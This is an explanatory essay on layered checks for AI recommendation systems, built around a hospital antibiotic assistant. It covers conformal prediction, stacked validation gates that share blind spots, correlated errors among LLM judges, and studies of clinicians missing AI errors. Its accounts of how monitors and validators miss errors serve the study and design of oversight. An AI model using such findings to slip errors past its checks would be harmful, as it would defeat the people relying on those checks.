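A 90% average can hide much worse results for some people. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted the attitudes to AI of 4,591 US adults. Their prediction sets met the target of containing the true answer 90% of the time overall, but the gap between the best- and worst-served of 12 groups, defined by race and education, averaged 13.5 percentage points. Part of this gap is probably chance, because it was only 5.6 points when each group's results were first averaged over 100 repetitions.

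Setting a separate threshold for each group, the obvious remedy, widened the gap to 14.7 points. Some groups had fewer than 50 calibration cases, the smallest only 32, so their thresholds were unstable. Pulling each threshold towards the overall one, with the weight n/(n + 50), reduced the gap to 13.3 points, hardly better than using one threshold for everyone.

Abstention can be unfair in the same way. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the differences between groups. Salem and colleagues set a 10% limit on the error rate. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Their alternative tests each group separately, which takes more data. Keeping the chance of wrongly approving any of five groups at 5% means allowing each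 group only 1%, which raises the number of error-free cases each group needs from 29 to 44.

When a group is too small to pass, their system falls back on a broader group. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a similar fallback, in which categories with too few cases use the threshold for all the data. The guarantee then applies to the broader group, not to the rare one. Making the groups ever smaller doesn't solve the problem either. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee useful sets for every kind of individual from a finite sample without further assumptions.

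For the three patients with the immune disorder, the assistant would do better to abstain and show the physician the three successes out of three beside the result for the larger group. But if it always abstains, physicians may avoid the drug for such patients, and the hospital may never collect 29 cases. The hospital would reach that number sooner by sharing records with other hospitals, provided their patients are similar.

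## Which errors get past the gates?

Suppose the antibiotic assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Three gates check them in turn, with catch rates of 60%, 50% and 50%. Each gate also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct recommendations that reach it. If the gates make their mistakes independently, the numbers fall like this:

| | Wrong ones left | Correct ones left | Correct ones blocked for each wrong one caught |
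|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gates | 100 | 900 | |
| After gate 1 (60%) | 40 | 855 | 0.75 |
| After gate 2 (50%) | 20 | 812 | 2.1 |
| After gate 3 (50%) | 10 | 772 | 4.1 |

Together the gates catch 90% of the errors, more than any one gate catches alone. But about 128 of the 218 recommendations they block are correct.

A fourth gate like the third would catch 5 more errors and block another 39 correct recommendations. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation is at least 8.7 times as bad as an abstention. If a better model made only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the same three gates would catch 9 of those errors and block 141 correct recommendations, so a hospital that upgrades its model should check whether it still needs every gate.

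When several validators judge the same proposal, the rule for combining their verdicts matters too. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) simulated three validators for software work. In the most extreme case, where each validator was right only half the time, requiring all three to approve let through 1.6% of the bad work but refused 87.6% of the good. Requiring only one approval let through 10.5% of the bad work and still refused 52.5% of the good, because a single "blocker" verdict stopped a task whatever the others decided.

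### When gates share a mistake

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 errors come from one outdated dosing entry that all three gates rely on. No gate can catch these. The gates reduce the other 50 errors to 5, so 55 wrong recommendations reach the physician instead of 10.

Testing each gate separately would not reveal the problem. Each gate would be tested on all 100 errors, and the catch rates would be 30%, 25% and 25%. Multiplying the miss rates (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.75) predicts that 39 errors will remain, which is still well below the actual 55.

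A common picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies to AI safety. Each layer has holes, and an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. A shared cause lines them up. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, treats such a cause as a separate term in the probability that all barriers fail. For three gates, this gives

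share of errors missed by all = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

where q is the share of errors that no gate can catch, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the gates' miss rates for the rest. With q at 0.5, the result is 0.55, as above. Even with q at 0.1, the shared cause would account for 10 of the 19 remaining errors.

Adding more gates of the same kind does little to catch errors that they all miss for the same reason. Prifti and colleagues consider validators that each miss 20% of defects. Three of them together miss 0.8% if they fail independently and 20% if they always fail together. If a shared blind spot affects 30% of the checks, the three miss 6.6%, and two more validators would lower that only to 6.0%. The 30% is illustrative, not measured.

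Measurements do show that language models make many of the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5.

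Choosing better judges may not prevent correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among highly accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

Combining different kinds of gate looks more promising. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a layer of fixed rules and a language-model judge together missed 1.3% of the actions they should have blocked, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. Two language-model judges missed 5.2%, compared with a predicted 1.1%. But a rule and a model that both use the outdated dosing entry will still make the same mistake. The hospital would need a gate that compares the dose with a separately maintained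 source, such as the manufacturer's current prescribing information.

### Errors that no gate checks for

Some errors get through even when every gate works as designed. Suppose the rules permit two antibiotics for an infection, one of which cures 95% of patients and the other 80%. An assistant that proposes the weaker drug breaks no rule. The hard gates of Misra and colleagues would also let that drug through, because usefulness affects only the ranking. Gates can remove options but not add them, so if the generator never proposes the better drug, the ranking cannot place it above the weaker one.

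An input can also be wrong but plausible. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, a patient with failing kidneys may get someone else's result of 85. The value is recent, complete and within the normal range. A gate might detect the mistake by comparing it with last month's result of 25, but not if this is the patient's first test.

The rule itself may also be wrong. If someone types the kidney cutoff as 3 instead of 30, the gate lets through nearly every patient it should stop.

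The errors a gate can catch also depend on the information it receives. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs of tasks on de-identified patient records, some by AI agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. Six language models then judged both the correct runs and the altered copies.

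When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Their catch rate would have looked respectable in a test with only faulty runs, even though they could not distinguish correct runs from faulty ones. When they also saw the actions and the record system's responses, they flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs and a far larger share of the faulty ones.

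The antibiotic assistant's problem appears in this study too. In 38 of the faulty runs, Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check but left the order in place. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38. Language-model judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of all planted errors. That figure applies to eight kinds of error that Ghafouri defined in advance. A rule-based checker also helped select the correct runs, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a checker blocks correct work.

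### What the remaining errors look like

Planted errors may be easier to catch than those a system makes on its own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

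None of the five wrong claims was invented. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another presented a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, the strongest class. A second AI judge had disputed three of the five. Of all the claims it disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of randomly chosen claims, so disagreement between judges is a good reason to ask a person to check a claim. The experts reviewed only accepted claims, so the study doesn't show how many correct claims the verifier rejected.

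*CausalOdyssey* (2026) presents a system for diagnosing rare diseases, with a verifier that confirms, flags or refutes the leading diagnosis. Among 1,108 patients, that diagnosis was right in 51.4% of the cases the verifier confirmed and in 12.1% of those it refuted. If a hospital blocked every refuted diagnosis, about one in eight of those it blocked would be correct, and nearly half of the confirmed diagnoses it let through would be wrong. The paper instead recommends treating a refutation as a reason to investigate further.

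A small test in *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes-screening system, shows how a default setting can cause misses. A language model checked 20 claims that the cited guideline supported and 20 that it did not. The model caught 16 of the unsupported claims. In three of the four misses, its verdict was "uncertain", which the software counted as a pass. The model wrongly rejected none of the 20 supported claims, but by the calculation in the previous section, that result is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection as high as 13.9%.

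### Gates on financial warnings

*DeXposure-Claw* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation-only system for supervisors of decentralised finance, where software on blockchains handles lending and trading. Each week the system forecasts how exposed about 4,300 platforms will be to one another. A language model then drafts "tickets" that name platforms and recommend one of four actions: monitor, investigate, reduce exposure, or prepare a contingency plan. The last two count as interventions.

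Two gates limit these interventions. If the data-health score is below 0.7, the system may recommend only monitoring or investigating. If the mean confidence of its alerts is below 0.6, it may not recommend an intervention either. Data health is the average of four checks, including freshness and missing values. A score of 0 for freshness and 1 for the other three gives 0.75, so completely outdated data could pass the first gate.

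The researchers tested the system on 29 weeks of data from 2025. They counted an intervention as false if the platform it named was not among the 5% with the largest losses over the next four weeks.

| Version | Weeks with an intervention | False-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with both gates | 0 of 29 | Undefined |
| Fixed rules without the confidence gate | Not reported | 42.9% |
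| Claude Opus 4.7 without the safety gate | 17 of 29 | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the safety gate | 16 of 29 | 43.7% |

With fixed rules, the confidence gate prevented false interventions by preventing all interventions. With Opus 4.7, gating hardly changed anything. The published formula for an alert's confidence may explain part of this:

confidence = data health × 1 / (1 + v) × 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

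Here v measures how much the simulated forecasts vary, and h is the number of weeks ahead. If the logarithm is natural, confidence is only 0.59 one week ahead even with perfect data and no variation, and it is lower for longer forecasts. A gate set at 0.6 would therefore never open. This fits the result for fixed rules, but Opus 4.7 recommended interventions in 16 weeks, so the software presumably applies the gate differently in that case.

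Shu and colleagues removed other parts of the fixed-rule version. Without its stress scenarios, the share of named platforms that were in the worst-hit group fell from 60% to zero. Removing the data-health gate made no difference on clean data, so they tested that gate by damaging the data and switching off the confidence gate.

With 90% of the network's links and platform data hidden, data health fell to 0.59 and the gate blocked every intervention. Without the gate, the system made 57 interventions, 51% of them false. The gate therefore blocked nearly as many correct interventions as false ones, a loss that the headline rate of zero false interventions does not include.

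With 80% hidden, data health was still 0.75 and the gate never triggered. The false-intervention rate was 40% with the gate on and 54% with it off, but the gate can't have caused this difference because it did nothing in either run.

The system missed far more platforms than a gate could affect. About 283 platforms belonged to the worst-hit group each week, and the gated Opus 4.7 version named only about 1.2% of them. It could also be wrong while citing sound evidence. In one week it recommended reducing exposure to the three largest platforms and quoted a real forecast of what would happen if the largest failed, but none of the three was in the worst-hit group. A gate that only checked whether the evidence existed would have passed this recommendation.

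### Five validators in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* compares validators by whether a simulated plant keeps running. The plant has a reactor and a distillation column, and the researchers ran it through 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an AI agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

The agent proposes up to three commands at a time. In one arrangement, the software sends any command that the plant's interface can execute. In the other four, a validator must also approve the command. One validator is an LLM judge, which is a second call to the same model. Another is a digital twin that simulates the next 30 minutes. The remaining two use the hard gates from ADMITBench. One applies T0 to T3, which check the record, evidence, hazard and permission, and the other adds T4, which simulates the consequences. If a validator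 rejects a proposal, the agent can try again, up to four times in total.

The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the repeated version, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, only new events such as a serious alarm led to another decision.

| Model | No validator | LLM judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
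| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Validation sometimes helped a lot. In the drum-leak scenario, the repeated version of GPT-5 nano without a validator lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, versus 46 with no agent. With the digital twin as validator, the agent kept the plant running until the leak ended.

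The LLM judge was the least reliable validator. In the repeated version, it approved some proposals that preceded plant stops and rejected others that might have helped. Adding T4 to the other gates also gave no consistent benefit. Plant stops increased in three rows, decreased in one and stayed the same in the fifth. Extra wrongful rejections could explain this, but so could chance, because the researchers ran each combination only once per scenario.

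The largest improvement, from 13 stops to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B, may have come mostly from getting the model to act rather than from blocking bad commands. Without a validator, this small model did nothing in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. With T0 to T3, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The gates require a structured record and return specific feedback, which may have prompted the model to propose a useful command.

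A separate offline test comes closer to measuring a catch rate. The T0–T4 gates blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, or 60%. They admitted all 20 proposals from an ideal policy, but that policy chose only from options already known to be admissible, so this result is almost no evidence of how often the gates wrongly reject proposals. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, no single action the researchers tried kept the plant within safe limits, and the best response was to escalate.

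These results don't transfer directly to a system that only recommends, because the simulation carried out every approved command. The simulation also paused while the agent and validator worked. With GPT-5 nano in the event-driven version, a decision took 8 seconds without a validator and 118 seconds with the digital twin, a delay that could matter in a real plant. The twin matched the simulated plant exactly, but no real plant has an exact twin. The number of stops depends on the proposals, rejections and retries together, so it doesn't show how many bad commands each validator caught or how many good ones it blocked.

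### How a hospital could measure both rates

A hospital can't calculate a catch rate from everyday use, because nobody records unnoticed errors. It could plant known errors, as Ghafouri did, but that would measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

Physicians could also review random samples of the recommendations that the gates passed and blocked. Based on the numbers at the start of this section, about 29 of every 50 blocked recommendations would be correct, so even a small review would show that the gates were blocking correct ones. A sample of 100 passed recommendations would contain about one error if the gates failed independently, and about seven if half of the errors came from the outdated dosing entry. Reviewers would need to check doses against a different source, or they would accept the outdated entry too.

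## Do human operators catch the errors that reach them?

In the example above, the gates leave the physician with 10 wrong recommendations among 782, or 55 if half of the errors come from the outdated dosing entry. The physician is the last check and, like any gate, has a catch rate. Experiments suggest rates from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the kind of error and who is looking for it.

In most of these experiments, researchers give people a task, mix wrong advice with right advice, and count how often people still reach the right answer.

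### Physicians with wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's original recommendations, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

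Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors. They looked at the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% when all six recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when three contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% when errors were present.

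These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the physicians who received errors also had three cases with good advice. If they did as well on those three as the other physicians did, they must have scored 61.7% on the three with wrong advice, since the average of 84.9 and 61.7 is 73.3. The same calculation for the top-choice diagnosis also gives 61.7%. A physician with a wrong recommendation would have reached the right diagnosis about six times in ten, instead of nine. Using the adjusted gaps lowers the estimates to between 54% and 57%.

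Every participant had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show how many of these physicians would have missed the same diagnoses without it. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

### When the system breaks down during use

The share of bad advice can also change while people are using a system, for example if a software update garbles the laboratory's units. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

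The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand, so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten, and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

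Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there meant overruling the AI. Participants therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The mismatched displays don't seem to explain the drop. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, using the same sound and the same display. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, participants did worse with the AI than without it.

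Few participants realised that the system had deteriorated. When questioned after the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the block where the AI was always wrong. The published procedure mentions no feedback on individual answers, so participants could judge the AI only against their own hearing.

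An operator can catch individual errors without noticing that the system is faulty. A physician who overrules six wrong recommendations out of ten, thinking each is a one-off, has no reason to call the people who maintain the software. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction because they can monitor results across many patients.

A steady fall in accuracy to 0% is an unusual fault. An AI that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is always right, once somebody notices. Real faults are more likely to be partial or intermittent, and could be harder to spot. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so order may have affected the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no vital signs to compare with the sound, either of which might have helped.

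### Overruling advice that is right

People also reject good advice, just as gates do. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%. They must have rejected between 9% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how they did on the block's single wrong one.

Even the lower figure matters for the hospital's assistant. Suppose its physicians catch 58% of wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 9% of correct ones. Of the 782 recommendations that pass the gates, 10 are wrong and 772 are correct. The physicians would stop about 6 of the wrong ones and reject about 69 of the correct ones. Many of those 69 patients would still get a suitable drug, since an infection often has more than one good treatment, whereas rejecting a correct answer about heart sounds always produces a wrong one.

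Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. One is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was 90% accurate, and they missed the second in all the later blocks. A hospital needs to decide which standard it is using, because a physician who improves on the results of a poor system may still worsen the results of a good one.

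### Deciding before seeing the advice

One group of participants classified each recording before seeing the advice, to test a remedy called cognitive forcing. The idea is that people who have committed to an answer will use the advice to check it, instead of starting from the advice. The researchers predicted that this group would be better at detecting and overruling wrong recommendations.

In the last block, the decide-first group got 52% right and participants who saw the AI's recommendation at the start got 65%, the opposite of what was predicted. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, so chance could explain it. But the effect of the falling reliability differed significantly between the groups, and there was no sign that deciding first helped over all four blocks.

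The decide-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so its members must have been changing correct answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they did so because repeated disagreement from an AI with an advertised accuracy of 96% made them doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, although their unaided accuracy had not, and their trust in the AI dropped significantly only by the fourth.

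*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which order did matter. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it, especially when a language model's explanation came first. This is compatible with the heart-sound trial, because a later suggestion can still change people's minds if they trust it more than their own judgement.

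### How much the catch rate varies

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, of a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

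*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller difference among clinicians who used a support tool to diagnose autism. They diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study, mostly of nurses. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

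| Experiment | Who took part | How often they were right, or rejected the advice, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Autism diagnosis | Clinicians | 40% |
| Primary-care cases | Mostly nurses | 50% |
| Heart sounds, last block | Physicians and final-year students | 58% |
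| Written cases, estimated from the averages | AI-trained physicians | About 62% |

The figures in this table do not all measure quite the same thing, so ranking the professions by them would be a mistake. A radiologist choosing among several mammogram categories may see that the suggestion is wrong but choose another wrong category, and is then counted as having missed the error. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one, so even a person who guesses looks fairly vigilant.

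Operators may also detect a problem and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw misleading AI risk estimates alongside breast images, then chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had picked the correct category, the resident still changed the plan to follow the AI's wrong estimate. Residents paired a wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

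The antibiotic assistant could produce the same split. A physician might read the old letter about kidney disease, record the disease correctly, and then sign for the usual dose because the assistant recommends it. If the hospital audited only what physicians wrote about the patient's condition, it would conclude that they were paying attention and miss the dosing error.

### Errors that the AI made by itself

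Planted errors allow a clean comparison, but the researcher decides how obvious they are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used the errors that a working image-analysis model made on its own. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors in both directions on the rest.

The 28 participants were pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. This percentage matters because a common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true percentage is lower and the pathologist overestimates it, the sequencing may miss a mutation that affects treatment. Two weeks later, the participants saw the same images again, this time with the model's estimates.

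The AI improved the estimates overall. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

The results for the 25% threshold are less favourable. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold after taking the other side when working alone. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review of medical studies found.

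That 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and there was nothing to catch, so it doesn't mean that participants missed 7% of the AI's errors or caught 93%. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 168 judgements, and that the participants had been right on their own in 120 of them. Following the AI in 38 of those 120 would be a rate of 32%.

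Some of the 38 may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. A person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same number, and an estimate near the 25% line can easily cross it. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't separate these changes from the effect of the advice.

Participants rarely just copied the AI's estimate. A statistical model of their answers gave a weight of 0.55 to a participant's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Someone who had said 20% alone and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would therefore settle at around 29%, which puts the sample on the other side of the threshold. When a decision depends on a cutoff, as with the kidney rule, partly trusting a wrong estimate can do as much harm as trusting it completely.

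People abandoned a correct answer 19 times in each half of the experiment, with and without the countdown. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

### Discharge summaries in an emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a newer trial that followed documents for real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. For the other, they started from a draft by a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 59 template-based documents and 58 that began as AI drafts.

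Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly in the same drafts.

Doctors may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it starts from something that really is in the notes and becomes a correctly spelled medical term in roughly the right place. Suppose a draft expands "RA" to "rheumatoid arthritis" in an emergency note, where it often means "room air" (the patient is breathing without extra oxygen). That error may be harder to notice than a false statement that a child has had a seizure, which the doctor who treated the child would recognize at once.

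Of the 44 errors of these two kinds, 20 remained in the signed papers. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians. For the 58 AI-assisted documents, by the formula for zero failures, that result is compatible with a true rate of serious discrepancies as high as 5%. Families understood the papers about equally well whichever method the staff used.

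Yesil points out that counts of doctors' edits don't measure the errors doctors fail to notice. A hospital that monitored only edits would see that doctors had changed 83% of the drafts, and might take this as proof of careful review. To find the missed errors, the hospital has to compare the unedited draft, the signed version and the patient's record.

This is the most realistic of the trials, though it took place in one department and did not follow the children's health after they left. Unlike in the diagnostic experiments, the doctors had met the patients and could compare a draft with what they remembered, which probably raised the catch rate.

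### Whether the problem is AI or any wrong advice

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from any source lowers accuracy, so a drop in accuracy after bad AI advice does not by itself show a bias towards machines. A physician may also follow a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague. The trials by Qazi and by Schlicker can't rule this explanation out, because all the advice in them was labelled as coming from AI.

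Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did vary the source. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Like the cadets, these people were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

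The source of the advice made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which fits Zwaan's argument. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by researchers who studied physicians' responses to inaccurate advice, still draws a practical distinction, because nobody can regulate what physicians tell each other, but designers can change how an AI system presents its advice.

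The objection doesn't make the missed errors less serious for a hospital, but it does mean that the assistant should be compared with a human colleague. If physicians follow a colleague's bad suggestions as readily as the assistant's, replacing the colleague with the assistant adds no new weakness, as long as the assistant isn't wrong more often. But an outdated dosing entry in the assistant affects every patient whose treatment depends on it, while one colleague's mistake affects only a few.

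### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone than the public to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public switched about equally often in both cases.

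The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to defend an initial answer, so switching after advice isn't clearly a bias.

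The three years between the surveys are also a problem, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and made many people more familiar with AI and its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task did not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people outside elite groups had probably not changed much. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, so the results are only indirect evidence about officers choosing targets in a war.

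The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide to the three features. This restriction is reasonable because people can't be expected to catch errors they have no way to check.

### Experts and staff who do overrule the system

Some evidence suggests that operators can be more resistant to incorrect AI advice. The pilot study with nurses contrasts its results with Küper and colleagues' 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment and relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists were looking at the kind of image they see every day, while the nurses read short descriptions of primary-care cases. A 2025 survey also found weaker automation bias among experts working on their own tasks.

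The effect of experience within a single study is less consistent. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Experience more than doubled the rate at which mammogram readers caught errors, but the most experienced still missed over half. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no detectable difference. Specialising in cardiology might have made one, but only about one in ten participants were cardiology specialists.

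The strongest example of resistance comes from real decisions rather than an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had corrupted some of the scores. Staff often overrode the corrupted scores, and were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk.

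Those staff had other information about the families, including what the caller had said. A score that clashes with a detailed account of a child's situation is easier to doubt than a label on a heart sound. The same contrast appears in the discharge papers, where doctors removed most of the invented statements but left most of the wrong abbreviations. People seem to catch errors well when they have independent knowledge that contradicts the output, and much less well when the output is their main evidence. This interpretation draws on very different studies, none of which tested it.

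A physician who has just examined a patient may have a good chance of stopping an antibiotic that is plainly unsuitable for them. It would probably be much harder to catch a dose that is slightly too high for the patient's kidney function if nobody has measured it.

### Errors of omission

Nearly all of these results concern errors of commission, so they show little about how often people notice something the system fails to display.

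The heart-sound trial comes close to testing whether people notice a problem that the AI fails to flag. Of its 20 wrong recommendations, 12 labelled a normal heart abnormal and 8 labelled an abnormal heart normal. A participant who accepted one of those 8 would have missed a disease, which resembles an omission. But the AI gave an explicit answer for every recording, and participants had to listen to each one and classify it anyway, so nobody had to realise without a prompt that there was something to look for. The main results also combine the two kinds of mistake.

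The unsupported statements and wrong abbreviations in the discharge drafts were also visible in the text. Yesil doesn't report how many facts were missing from the drafts, so the catch rates of 82% and 27% can't be applied to omissions.

Skitka's simulated-flight experiment remains the closest match, but the participants were students using a much simpler aid. It shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be for a physician using a language model.

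A hospital could use simulated cases to measure how often physicians catch an omission. Suppose every case is missing the kidney result that the drug depends on. One group of physicians gets the assistant's proposal with a warning about the missing result, a second gets the proposal without the warning, and a third gets only the patient's record. The catch rate is the share of physicians in each group who order the kidney test. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether the assistant makes physicians less likely to notice that the result is missing.

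### Errors that have already passed a gate

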